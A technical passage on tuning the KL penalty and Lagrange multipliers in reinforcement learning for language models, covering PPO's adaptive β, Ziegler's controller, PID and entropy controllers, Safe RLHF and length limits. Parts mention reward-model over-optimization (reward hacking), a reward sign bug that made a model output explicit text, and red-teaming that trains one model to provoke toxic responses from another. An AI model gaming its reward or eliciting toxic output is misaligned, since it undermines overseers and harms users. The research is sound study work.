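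KL limits how far a model moves but not in which direction. In one run described by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model still wrote natural language, but it learned to produce sexually explicit text whatever the prompt, because the labellers had instructions to rate such text very low.

### From penalty weight to multiplier

In the terms of a CMDP, KL is the cost and the target is the limit d. For a fixed β, the best policy is

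π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) e^(r/β)

for a prompt x and a response y. This formula gives a rough idea of how β and KL are related. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best policy then raises the average reward by 1/β and has a KL of 1/(2β²). A KL of 6 nats requires β = 0.29, while β = 0.15 gives 22 nats, so halving β quadruples KL.

KL is a curved function of the policy, unlike the expected cost of a robot task, so for any positive β there is only one best policy. The KL penalty therefore damps oscillation somewhat by itself, although less when β is small.

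In practice, a fixed β does not determine KL, because training stops before the model reaches its best policy. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different KL values, which made the models hard to compare. For their style tasks, they therefore set KL targets of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for positive text, and let a controller adjust β.

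### PPO's rule: halve or double

An earlier controller came with PPO itself. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a KL penalty as an alternative to clipping. After each policy update, the program measures the KL divergence d between the old and new policies and compares it with a target:

- if d < target/1.5, β is halved
- if d > 1.5 × target, β is doubled

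Between these bounds, β stays the same. This KL measures the size of one update, not the distance from a reference model, so many small updates may still move the policy far from its starting point.

Each correction adds log 2 to log β or subtracts it, and the corrections accumulate, so the rule is a coarse form of integral control. It responds quickly but may overcorrect. If KL is proportional to 1/β², as in the bell-curve example, doubling β cuts KL from 1.6 times the target to 0.4 times the target. The rule then halves β, KL returns to 1.6 times the target, and the cycle repeats. If KL is proportional to 1/β instead, the first correction brings it to 0.8 times the target, which is inside the band. Schulman and colleagues rarely saw large deviations from the target and found that the algorithm was not very sensitive to the constants 1.5 and 2.

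*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) compared adaptive β, fixed β and clipping on seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds each, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping scored 0.82, the best adaptive setting 0.74 and the best fixed β 0.72, so adapting β added little over a well-chosen constant. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) still uses the adaptive rule, with a target of 0.02 and β kept between 0.01 and 5, a range that takes nine doublings to cross.

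### The Ziegler controller

The controller of Ziegler and colleagues uses KL from the reference model and makes much smaller corrections:

e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β (1 + K e), with K = 0.1

The error e is relative to the target and clipped to ±20%, so when the target is 6, a KL of 60 has the same effect on β as a KL of 7.2. β therefore changes by at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% per update. At that rate, it needs about 35 updates to double (1.02³⁵ ≈ 2) and about as many to halve.

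Whether 35 updates is slow depends on the length of training. The style runs used 2 million episodes in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 updates. β could therefore double in 35 updates, which is less than 2% of a run.

In the code that OpenAI released, the gain is proportional to batch size. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Hugging Face, 2023) documents that the code multiplies β by 1 + e × n/10,000, where n is the number of episodes in the batch. A batch of 1,024 gives a gain of about 0.1, matching the paper. A batch of 512 halves the gain, so β takes twice as many updates to double, but still about 35,000 episodes. With a batch as large as 50,000, a single update with KL well below the target would set β to zero, and later updates could not raise it because they only multiply it.

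The same guide describes the KL in this controller as the distance between the current and previous policies. PPO's rule uses that distance, but the Ziegler rule uses the distance from the reference model. A program with this error would apply a target of 6 nats to single updates and drive β toward zero.

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) adopted the rule with a gain of 0.2, so β can double in 18 updates. PyTorch also provides the rule as a ready-made class, `AdaptiveKLController`.

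### A proportional controller that integrates

Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a "log-space proportional controller". The change in log β is indeed proportional to the error, but log β itself is a sum. Taking logarithms of the update gives

log βₜ₊₁ = log βₜ + log(1 + K eₜ) ≈ log βₜ + K eₜ

and therefore

log βₜ ≈ log β₀ + K (e₀ + e₁ + … + eₜ₋₁)

This is integral control of log β, with K as the integral gain and a cap on the rate. In a true proportional controller, log β would depend only on the current error and return to its starting value whenever KL reached the target. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converters, multiplies β by e^(α(KL − target)). Here log β is exactly a sum of errors, apart from limits on β, but *PowerGenie* also calls this proportional control.

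Raising a proportional gain adds damping, so someone who thinks K is a proportional gain might raise it to stop an oscillation. But K is an integral gain, and raising it makes the integral faster without adding damping.

The clipping gives some protection against windup. Like a limit on how fast λ may change, it lets β fall as fast as it rises, so the controller can reverse the increase in β from a long violation in about the time the violation lasted.

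### KL passes its target while β catches up

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so KL is zero and the controller immediately lowers β. By the time KL reaches its target, β may be far too small, even if it started at the right value.

In the bell-curve example, let x be the increase in average reward, so that KL = x²/2, and suppose each policy update changes x by 0.173 (1 − βx). With a target of 6 nats and β fixed at its correct value of 0.29, KL rises smoothly to 6 without exceeding it. In the next table, β starts at the same value but a controller adjusts it. In the dual ascent column, the controller adds 0.0048 × (KL − 6) to β, which has the same effect as the Ziegler rule when β is correct and the error is small. The figures are calculated as if the updates were continuous.

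| Event | Ziegler rule | Dual ascent |
|---|---|---|
| KL first reaches 6 | update 32, β = 0.16 | update 21, β = 0 |
| KL peaks | update 54, at 9.4 | update 33, at 11.8 |
| KL returns to 6 | update 80, β = 0.36 | update 47, β = 0.44 |
| Lowest KL after that | 5.1 | 4.1 |

Dual ascent responds to the full size of the error. It removes the whole penalty within 11 updates and later restores it quickly, so KL overshoots the target by more than it does under the Ziegler rule, but the Ziegler overshoot lasts almost twice as long. In both cases the swings then die out because the curvature of KL damps them.

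Two changes reduce the overshoot. The first is to hold β at 0.29 until KL first reaches 80% of the target, which lowers the peak from 9.4 to about 6.7. This works only if the starting β is roughly right. The second is to add a real proportional term to log β. For small errors in this example, a proportional gain of 1.5 gives critical damping. With that gain, a KL 10% above the target would immediately raise β by about 15%.

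The multiplicative form does have an advantage over dual ascent. It works with relative changes, so K, unlike the step size in dual ascent, does not depend on the units of reward.

The cap on the rate lets the controller raise β by only about 2% per update, so it responds slowly to sudden jumps in KL. When Hugging Face reproduced the sentiment task with a larger GPT-2 model, KL reached 17.5 in one seed, almost three times the target of 6. A small difference in how PyTorch implements the Adam optimizer had made early policy updates too aggressive, and the practical remedy was to correct the optimizer rather than rely on the controller.

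### Fixed β, adaptive β or none

How recent recipes handle KL depends mainly on where the reward comes from. Those with a learned reward model still normally use a KL penalty, often with a fixed β. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents the fixed-weight objective as the standard one, and Ziegler and colleagues themselves used constants for summarization, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), the researcher acts as the controller, adjusting β between runs to keep KL within a chosen budget.

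Resetting the reference model during training, like lowering β, lets a model move further from where it started. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. After i rounds, the ideal result is the same as with the original reference model and a penalty of β/i, because each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of e^(r/β). In experiments, however, resetting the reference worked better than reducing β on that schedule. The paper attributes this to each reset keeping the policy near a region where the reward model was accurate.

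For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so there is no reward model to exploit. Several recipes for such tasks omit the KL term. *DAPO* (2025) argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found in experiments that the KL term held back improvement, particularly in the later stages of training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a small study of an agent escaping from a room, also trains without a KL penalty or a reference model.

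There are two arguments for keeping the KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at β = 0 the objective no longer refers to the original model, so training may erase abilities that the reward does not measure. The penalty can also stabilize training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. When rewards were rare and came only at the end of an episode, GRPO with β = 0 collapsed, and its error grew during training. A fixed β of 0.04 prevented this.

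That result is consistent with the recipes that have no reference model, because the penalty in *Target Policy Optimization* measured distance from the policy that had generated the current batch. It stabilized repeated training on the same data. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* takes one gradient step per batch, so it has no repeated training to stabilize. For its language-model runs on school mathematics, *Target Policy Optimization* used a much smaller penalty weight of 0.001.

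Adaptive weights are most useful when the scale of the reward is unknown. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model on the changes that reinforcement learning made to a teacher's output probabilities. The size of this signal depends on the β used to train the teacher, which the student's trainers cannot recover from the teacher's weights, so no single KL weight suits every pair of models. The method adjusts the weight based on the sign of the average training signal instead of a KL target.

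### PID control applied to β

*Pixelis* (2026), a system for reasoning about images, uses all three PID terms to keep KL between 0.10 and 0.20 nats per token. (A token is a word or part of a word.) With e as the KL minus the target of 0.15, the update is

β ← β (1 + 0.30 e + 0.05 I + 0.10 (e − e_prev))

where I is the running sum of the errors, limited to between −5 and 5. The program also smooths KL with a weight of 0.9 on the old average, keeps β between 0.001 and 100, and leaves out the derivative term for the first 100 steps.

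As in the Ziegler rule, the update multiplies the previous β, so each correction is added to log β. The term labelled proportional therefore acts as an integral, the integral term acts as a sum of sums, and the derivative term acts as a proportional one. Suppose KL stays at 0.20 for 20 steps, so that the summed error I rises from zero to 1. If KL then returns to 0.15 and stays there, β still grows by 5% per step and doubles in 14 steps. Only KL values below 0.15 can stop this growth.

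*Pixelis* reports that PID control settled faster and overshot less than purely proportional updates when the data changed. The gains were chosen to keep overshoot below 10% and the rise time below 200 steps, and the same gains worked in two kinds of training with an 8-billion-parameter model. The results support these settings, but raising the gain labelled derivative is the way to add damping, because that gain acts proportionally. Computing log β afresh at each step from the error, its sum and its rate of change would make each gain act as its name suggests.

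### Controlling entropy instead

Recipes without a KL term may still need to control entropy, the randomness of the model's choice of the next token. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers tends to reduce entropy until the model produces nearly the same reasoning every time and stops discovering better solutions. An entropy bonus counteracts this, but its weight is as hard to choose as β, because too small a weight has no effect and too large a one makes the output increasingly random.

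The method in the Skywork report adjusts the weight of an entropy bonus to keep entropy above a target. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the method applies the bonus only while entropy is below the target, using a stored coefficient that it updates.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, use a simpler update for the global weight α:

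α ← max(0, α + η sign(H* − H))

Here H is the current entropy and H* is the target, by default 40% of the entropy at the start of training. A relative target is useful because initial entropy varies widely with the model, the data and the sampling settings. The update is integral control at a constant rate. α moves by the same step however large or small the error is, so a large error cannot make it jump, but it also never quite settles.

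The method, AER, also gives harder questions a larger entropy bonus. An ablation on Qwen3-8B-Base tested the controller and this weighting separately. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was 46.0% with GRPO alone, 48.8% with a tuned fixed bonus, 53.5% with the controller, 53.7% with the weighting but without the controller, and 55.4% with both. Most of the gain was therefore possible without feedback control. The strongest competing method, which restricts updates on selected tokens, scored 55.0%.

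Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, built a proportional-integral controller that changes the weights of good and bad answers. Training on answers with above-average reward lowers entropy, while training on the others raises it. The controller calculates

α = K_P (H − H*) + K_I × (sum of past values of H − H*)

and multiplies the loss by 1 + α for good answers and by 1 − α for bad ones. It does this only for tokens with a probability above 95%, which affect entropy most. The settings are K_P = 1, K_I = 0.01 and H* = 0.1. If entropy is steady at 0.05, the proportional term immediately contributes −0.05 to α, and the integral needs 100 steps to contribute as much. Because the program recalculates α each time instead of adding to it, the proportional term really is proportional.

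In the experiments, the integral term mattered when the model trained on answers from an older version of itself. Proportional control alone could not hold entropy at the target, but the full controller could. Yang and colleagues prove that proportional control leaves a permanent error in this setting. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Method | Answers from an older policy | Answers from the current policy |
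|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3% | 55.2% |
| Proportional control | 52.2% | not reported |
| Skywork's entropy controller | not reported | 56.9% |
| Proportional-integral control | 54.7% | 58.7% |

They prove that proportional control is enough when the answers come from the current policy. But entropy fell in their uncontrolled on-policy runs, and steady downward pressure normally leaves a proportional controller with an offset. A small integral gain is therefore a sensible precaution there too. Skywork's controller kept entropy above the target but not at it, as expected from a rule that only enforces a lower bound.

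Holding entropy at a target helps only if the target is well chosen. Zhang and colleagues got their best average accuracy with a target of 40% of the initial entropy. Accuracy was lower with targets of 30% or less and with targets above 80%. Yang and colleagues list the manual choice of target as a limitation and expect little benefit where entropy is already stable.

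## Multipliers for safety, reward and length constraints in language models

Besides limiting KL divergence, people who train language models can use multipliers to limit how harmful or long responses are, how often they turn into gibberish, or how far training pushes one component of the reward. They use the methods of constrained reinforcement learning, treating each response as an episode, but the conditions differ from those in robotics.

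Harmful text written during training usually reaches no user, so the cost and λ at the end of training matter most, and guarantees that cover only the average over training are of little use. Language model runs are also shorter. Several of those described below had 100 to 500 updates, compared with 1,750 iterations in the robot experiments of Spoor and colleagues. A slow multiplier may complete only part of a cycle in that time, in which case the log contains a single overshoot and the final model depends on when training ended.

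Sampling takes a lot of compute, because a large model has to generate every response token by token. Harmfulness constraints also need a second network to score the responses, and its errors enter the constraint directly. However, the KL penalty in most of these recipes adds some damping.

### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a constraint on harmfulness to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training that Ziegler and colleagues used for writing style. A model that refuses every question is harmless but unhelpful, so they asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each one safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which gives unsafe responses positive scores and safe ones negative scores.

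The labels are needed to set a limit because rankings determine only the differences between scores, so a cost model trained on rankings alone has no meaningful zero.

Dai and colleagues constrained the average score, although ideally every response would score below zero. Constraining the average allows very safe responses to offset harmful ones. They trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds, with a limit of 0 in the first and a stricter limit of −3 in the other two.

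Their multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + α λ (J_C − d)

The factor λ on the right comes from differentiating the Lagrangian with respect to ln λ. For small steps, the rule approximately subtracts α times the violation from 1/λ, so 1/λ stores the running total of violations. The table compares the rule with dual ascent for α = 0.01 and a starting value of λ = 1.

| Sum of violations | λ with dual ascent | λ with the Safe RLHF rule |
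|---|---|---|
| +90 | 1.9 | 10 |
| +50 | 1.5 | 2 |
| −50 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| −100 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −900 | 0 | 0.1 |

λ grows very fast once it is large, and the published settings list no cap. After a long safe period, λ responds slowly. From 0.1, it needs violations adding up to 900 to return to 1, while dual ascent needs only 100 to climb from zero. Like the other logarithmic forms, the rule adds no damping. Dai and colleagues also estimated J_C with a moving average of the cost model's scores, which introduces a delay.

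They divided the policy objective by 1 + λ, as PPO-Lagrangian does, and split the KL penalty equally between the reward and the cost. After the division, the KL penalty has a weight of β/2 for any λ, which was 0.05 in their runs. If the whole penalty were in the reward, its weight would shrink as λ grew, and so would the damping it provides.

Dai and colleagues plotted λ and the smoothed cost for only the first round, in which λ fell once the model satisfied the constraint. The later rounds used α = 0.04 instead of 0.01, and only the resulting models' scores are available for them. Alpaca-7B's responses were split almost evenly between positive and negative cost. The first two rounds moved them toward lower cost, and the third mainly raised reward while most responses stayed harmless. By human labels, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This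 drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also brought new preference data and new reward and cost models, and the later rounds added prompts from researchers who had tried to provoke harmful answers.

A comparison with fixed weights better isolates the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues trained models on reward minus a constant times cost, with constants of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare the responses with Alpaca-7B's. The three largest and two smallest constants improved one objective at the expense of the other. Constants of 1 and 2 did better, but their plotted win rates were still below Safe RLHF's.

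The cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in the second and third. If its scores are too low on average, λ settles at too small a value, and the error does not show up in the logged cost and λ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) states that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy the constraint.

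*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed weight but applies it only to the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit. The penalty cannot wind up because the method keeps no running total of past violations. But the penalty's gradient switches between full strength and zero as cost crosses the limit, so a noisy cost estimate near the limit may turn the penalty on and off repeatedly.

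### Stopping a reward before it misleads

Training too long on an imperfect reward model eventually makes the outputs worse, which researchers call over-optimization. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used constraints to stop each reward at its "proxy point", the level where it stops being useful.

They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations with two rewards. One was METEOR, which measures word overlap with a reference reply, and the other checked whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. As a substitute for human ratings, they averaged six other automatic measures of wording and diversity. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. They fitted a surface to the scores from all ten runs and used its highest point as the joint target, at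 a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48. Because the two rewards are correlated, these values differed from the peaks for each reward separately.

Their best method keeps the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while requiring both rewards to equal their targets. An equality constraint needs a multiplier that can become negative, to push a reward back down when it exceeds its target. They bounded this multiplier between −1 and 1 with the tanh function. For inequality constraints, they used a sigmoid, which keeps the multiplier between 0 and 1.

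Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues also kept momentum low, at 0.1, because otherwise the multipliers stayed high for too long after the constraints were satisfied. The negative proportional gain of momentum predicts this delay. The bounding functions may add to it, since the gradient of the stored variable includes their slope. At a multiplier of 0.95, the slope of tanh is about a tenth of its value at zero, so a multiplier close to its bound responds slowly even to a large error. They also calculated violations from measured rewards, because the critics' early estimates were inaccurate and led to wrong weights.

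Each run had 128,000 steps, or 100 rounds of data collection. Over five seeds, the method with equality constraints and the method with lower bounds on the rewards both scored higher in evaluation than PPO with fixed weights, even though those weights were the best of ten tuning runs. When training lasted three times as long, the equality version was also more stable than PPO. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. A version that maximized both rewards while capping them did less well, which the researchers attribute to instability from rewarding and limiting the same quantity.

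Another version used occasional evaluation scores to search for the targets during a single run of 256,000 steps, which saved much of the computation. All versions need some access to the true objective. The experiments used a substitute for it, which was chosen because over-optimization occurs on it. The results therefore support the method in one small setting but do not show that people would prefer its replies.

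### RedRFT and the gibberish constraint

Red teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that train one language model to write prompts that draw toxic responses from another. These prompts may become nonsense, so some of the methods limit a gibberish detector's average score to 0.1.

With dual ascent, a poorly chosen learning rate caused severe oscillation of λ and made training unstable. Zheng and colleagues replaced the update with one that minimizes

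−(1 − y) ln(1 − λ) − y ln λ

where y is 1 if the average gibberish score exceeds its limit and 0 otherwise. The gradient raises λ in proportion to 1/λ after a violation and lowers it in proportion to 1/(1 − λ) otherwise. The size of the violation has no effect, so one very bad batch can't make λ jump more than a mild violation would.

This expression is the cross-entropy loss for predicting y, and its average is smallest when λ equals the share of updates with a violation. The rule therefore gradually forgets old violations, as a leaky integral does, which adds damping. As with a leaky integral, the drawback is that if the task requires λ = 0.7, λ can stay there only if about 70% of updates violate the limit. The rule cannot hold λ above 1. Implementations must also keep λ strictly between 0 and 1, because with the listed learning rate of 0.1, a plain gradient step after a violation at λ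 = 0.1 would move λ to 1.1, where the loss is undefined.

In the experiments, the new rule produced a steadier λ and fewer gibberish prompts, while toxicity scores stayed high. The evidence consists of learning curves, and GPT-2 always wrote the prompts. Zheng and colleagues also report that constrained methods balanced toxicity against the gibberish limit better than unconstrained ones, but the methods they compared also differed in their exploration bonuses.

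### Limits on response length

Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning often write far more than they need to. In *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a multiplier holds the average length L to a budget of B tokens:

λ ← min(Λ, max(0, λ + η (L/B − 1)))

A token count is exact, so this constraint avoids the problem of an unreliable cost model. But when the policy was trained with the same linear cost, the model soon produced extremely short, useless answers, because as long as λ was positive, shortening a response increased its reward even if it was already within the budget.

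The remedy was to set the policy's cost to zero for any response within the budget, while still updating λ from the average length. A multiplier that is too high then gives the policy no reason to shorten responses that already fit. This limits the harm from a multiplier that lags, but does not make it adapt faster.

A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so too large a penalty would make a long correct answer worth less than a short wrong one. Setting the cap Λ to B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the maximum length, prevents this. With a budget B of 1,500 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 0.6.

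The table gives average accuracy and response length on four mathematics benchmarks for two models with 1.5 billion parameters. LACONIC's budget was 2,000 tokens for DeepScaleR and 1,500 for DeepSeek.

| Method | DeepScaleR-1.5B | DeepSeek-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.1%, 5,176 tokens | 46.7%, 9,940 tokens |
| GRPO without length control | 48.4%, 3,484 tokens | 44.5%, 4,892 tokens |
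| Fixed length penalty | 47.2%, 3,277 tokens | 43.6%, 4,382 tokens |
| LACONIC | 50.3%, 2,462 tokens | 44.6%, 2,914 tokens |

LACONIC was more accurate than the fixed penalty and used fewer tokens, although the table includes only one setting of that penalty per model. Shorter responses also made training 19% faster than GRPO. The average test response still exceeded the budget. DeepScaleR used 3,976 tokens on AIME, the benchmark with the longest responses. This was almost twice its budget, because the multiplier had enforced the budget only on the training problems, where responses were capped at about 4,000 tokens.

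Liu, Zhao and colleagues found little difference between step sizes of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01, but their test is weak evidence about oscillation. At η = 0.002, responses twice as long as the budget raise λ by 0.002 per step, so λ would take 150 of the run's 300 steps to reach its cap of 0.3. For η = 0.01, they lowered the cap, so they did not test a fast multiplier with a wide range.

Other length controllers have a similar design. *Leash* (2025) combines a one-sided penalty with upper and lower limits on λ. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026) uses a multiplier as a baseline for a video-reasoning model, with a target of 2,500 tokens, a step size of 0.01 and a cap of 5. Its multiplier also responds to the average length, because the length reward is constant below the target and would not cause λ to fall.

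### An optimistic multiplier for alignment

None of these controllers has a proportional term. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, add damping through optimistic updates. They prove that the current policy and λ converge at a linear rate if both take optimistic steps. The proof requires a strictly safe policy, bounded rewards and a reference model that gives every response a positive probability. The guarantee is weaker for neural networks because the result may stay some distance from the solution, depending on sampling and approximation errors.

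The toy problem has two possible responses. One earns a reward of 1, but its probability must not exceed 0.3, which is also its probability under the reference model. With a KL weight β of 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, the plain method diverged and the optimistic method converged.

This example also shows how much damping the KL penalty supplies. Let u be the change in log(p/(1 − p)) from the solution. Close to the solution, where λ* = 1, plain simultaneous steps are approximately

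u ← u − 0.6 (λ − 1) − 0.6 β u

λ ← λ + 0.6 × 0.21 u

The β term damps the swings, but at β = 0.05 it is too weak, and each swing is about 1.7 times as large as the one a cycle earlier. Raising β above 0.126 would stop the growth. Alternating the steps, so that λ is updated using the new policy, would also stop it. Each swing would then shrink to about 70% of the one before, even at β = 0.05. The toy problem therefore doesn't show that optimism is necessary.

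In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. They used an optimistic update for log λ and describe a standard PPO update for the policy. The implemented method is therefore proportional-integral control of log λ with equal gains, whereas the method in their theorem updates both the policy and the multiplier optimistically.

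The experiment deliberately used step sizes that destabilize the plain method. The policy's learning rate was about five times that of the first Safe RLHF round, and the step size for λ was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04. The optimistic version satisfied the constraint and had better reward and safety scores. This is evidence that optimistic updates make training more tolerant of large steps, but the experiment does not show whether they improve a run with ordinary step sizes.

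### Calculating λ before training

The KL penalty also makes it possible to avoid the feedback loop altogether. For any fixed λ, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty still applies, with r − λc in place of the reward r, where c is the cost of a response. Substituting that policy into the Lagrangian leaves a function of λ alone:

D(λ) = β E[log Σ ρ(y|x) e^((r − λc)/β)] + λd

Here ρ is the reference model, the sum runs over responses y, and E is the average over prompts x. This function is convex and can be estimated from the reference model's responses. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) find the λ that minimizes it, then train the model once with that λ fixed. One version of their method uses learned reward and cost models, and the other uses preference data.

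The search for λ does not cycle, because the formula gives the best policy for each λ immediately, so the policy never lags behind λ. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) derives the curvature of a function of this kind. With one constraint, the curvature equals the variance of the constrained score under the ideal policy, averaged over prompts and divided by the KL weight. In a test on human preference data with two candidate responses per prompt, the policy maximized safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness. The calculated multiplier reduced the estimated violation of this constraint from 0.2394 to 0.0006 on the training data and to zero on the test data.

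The same curvature makes the result sensitive to errors in λ when β is small. Suppose reward and cost under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The ideal policy then changes average cost by (0.5 − λ)/β, so λ = 0.5 leaves average cost unchanged. At β = 0.1, a λ that is too low by 0.05 raises average cost by half a standard deviation, and training with a fixed λ cannot correct this.

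Estimating D(λ) also becomes harder as the trained model moves away from the reference. At a KL of 6 nats, the trained model's typical responses are about 400 times less likely under the reference model, so a few dozen reference samples per prompt will rarely include one. Li and colleagues also object that a neural network may be unable to reach the ideal policy. If so, the calculated λ is correct for a policy that training never produces.

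*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids that last problem by not training the model. The program samples several responses and returns the one with the highest r − λc, using a λ calibrated in advance. In tests with Llama and Qwen models, responses exceeded the cost limit when λ was smaller, while larger values kept them within the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

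## Choosing an update: what comparisons show

Most experiments on damped multipliers come from papers that propose a new method. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) instead compared existing updates in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In March 2026 they expanded the study from four tasks to eight and renamed it *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

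### Sixteen combinations of task and limit

The enlarged study used two cost limits per task, ten seeds and 2,480 training runs. That total is consistent with 2,000 runs for a sweep of 25 fixed multipliers on eight tasks, plus 480 runs for three methods in each of the 16 combinations of task and limit. The methods are dual ascent, PID control and a fixed multiplier chosen from the sweep. Spoor and colleagues averaged return and cost over the final 5% of training. The best feasible method in each combination is the one with the highest return among those whose mean cost met the limit.

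| Method | Best feasible method | Mean cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dual ascent | 7 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| PID | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Fixed multiplier | 2 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In the remaining combination, no method met the limit.

Seven wins against six is effectively a tie. The gap in the last column is larger, but PID's 7 of 16 is what a working integral controller would produce. Integral control steers cost to the limit, not below it, so noise should put the mean slightly above the limit about half the time. A mean of 25.1 also counts as a failure and 24.9 as a success, although costs vary between seeds by far more than that. The Button result with a standard deviation of 8.39, for example, has a standard error of about 2.7 for the mean over ten seeds.

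A likely reason for the fixed multiplier's poor results appears in the first version, where return rose almost linearly with cost. In that case, fixing λ at λ* does not determine where cost settles, as in the two-state task of Moskovitz and colleagues. In the first version, dual ascent matched the best fixed multiplier on the Circle and Goal tasks and earned more on Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues attribute the difference to how training proceeds under dual ascent, which starts with almost no penalty, so the agent first learns the task and then corrects its cost.

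### A single, weak PI setting

All PID runs used K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0. Under the formula K_P = K_I × period/π, equal gains give critical damping only if the cost oscillates with a period of about three iterations. In the running example, K_I = 0.0001 gives a period of 444 iterations, and K_P = 0.0001 shrinks each swing by only 4% per cycle. The positive K_P values in Stooke and colleagues' main experiment would be 25 to 100 times as large, even if their cost scale of 1/10 applied to both the measured cost and the penalty. The study therefore compares dual ascent with slow integral control and provides little evidence about a well-chosen proportional term. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that testing a single configuration is a limitation.

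Averages over the final 5% of training also leave out earlier violations. The first version included these, using six seeds, a cost limit of 25 and the same PI gains. The table gives the best return within the limit and the share of time steps in violation after cost first reached the limit.

| Task (point robot) | Dual ascent | PI control |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99; 44.7% | 47.82; 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76; 47.3% | limit never reached |
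| Button | 5.23; 24.4% | 4.17; 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04; 20.8% | 3.63; 2.2% |

λ oscillated noticeably under dual ascent and moved more steadily under PI control. Slower integration is enough to explain this. The step size for dual ascent was 0.035, or 350 times K_I if the program took plain gradient steps.

Slow integration also explains the failure on Goal. Unconstrained PPO has a cost of about 56 on this task in OmniSafe's benchmark, which is 31 above the limit. With a violation of that size, K_I = 0.0001 takes more than 300 iterations to raise λ by 1, and more than half of the fixed multipliers tested on Goal were above 4. The shares in the table leave out this long approach to the limit, so they make a slow controller look better than it is.

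Spoor and colleagues concluded that PID control "shifts the problem of stability rather than solves it". That is fair for this setting, but a control engineer who saw the same symptoms would raise both gains. Spoor and colleagues also question whether violations during training should be the main concern, since a designer can deploy the best policy from the whole run. This works in a simulator but not on a machine that can be damaged while it learns.

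### The baselines in the CSPO paper

Belouadah and colleagues compared their own method, CSPO, with dual ascent and PID control on nine tasks, with five seeds and a limit of 25. When cost is above the limit, CSPO replaces λ in the policy update with

λ + α v / |∇g|²

where v is the violation, ∇g is the cost gradient and α is a setting between 0 and 1. The added part is a proportional term that acts only during violations and weakens where cost changes steeply. In the running example, where |∇g|² is 2, α = 0.3 corresponds to K_P = 0.15 and α = 0.85 to K_P = 0.43.

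The next table covers only the two baselines. Return and cost are interquartile means (averages of the middle half of the values) over the last 100 of 500 epochs, where an epoch is one training iteration. Recovery time is the average number of epochs a violation lasts. Each cell in the last two columns gives dual ascent first, then PID.

| Task | Dual ascent: return; cost | PID: return; cost | Recovery time | Violations |
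|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, velocity | 3134; 24.3 | 3190; 25.3 | 14.0; 8.9 | 122; 135 |
| Humanoid, velocity | 6415; 25.5 | 6417; 26.4 | 9.7; 6.5 | 140; 124 |
| Cheetah, velocity | 1841; 24.6 | 2798; 24.2 | 26.3; 9.3 | 110; 118 |
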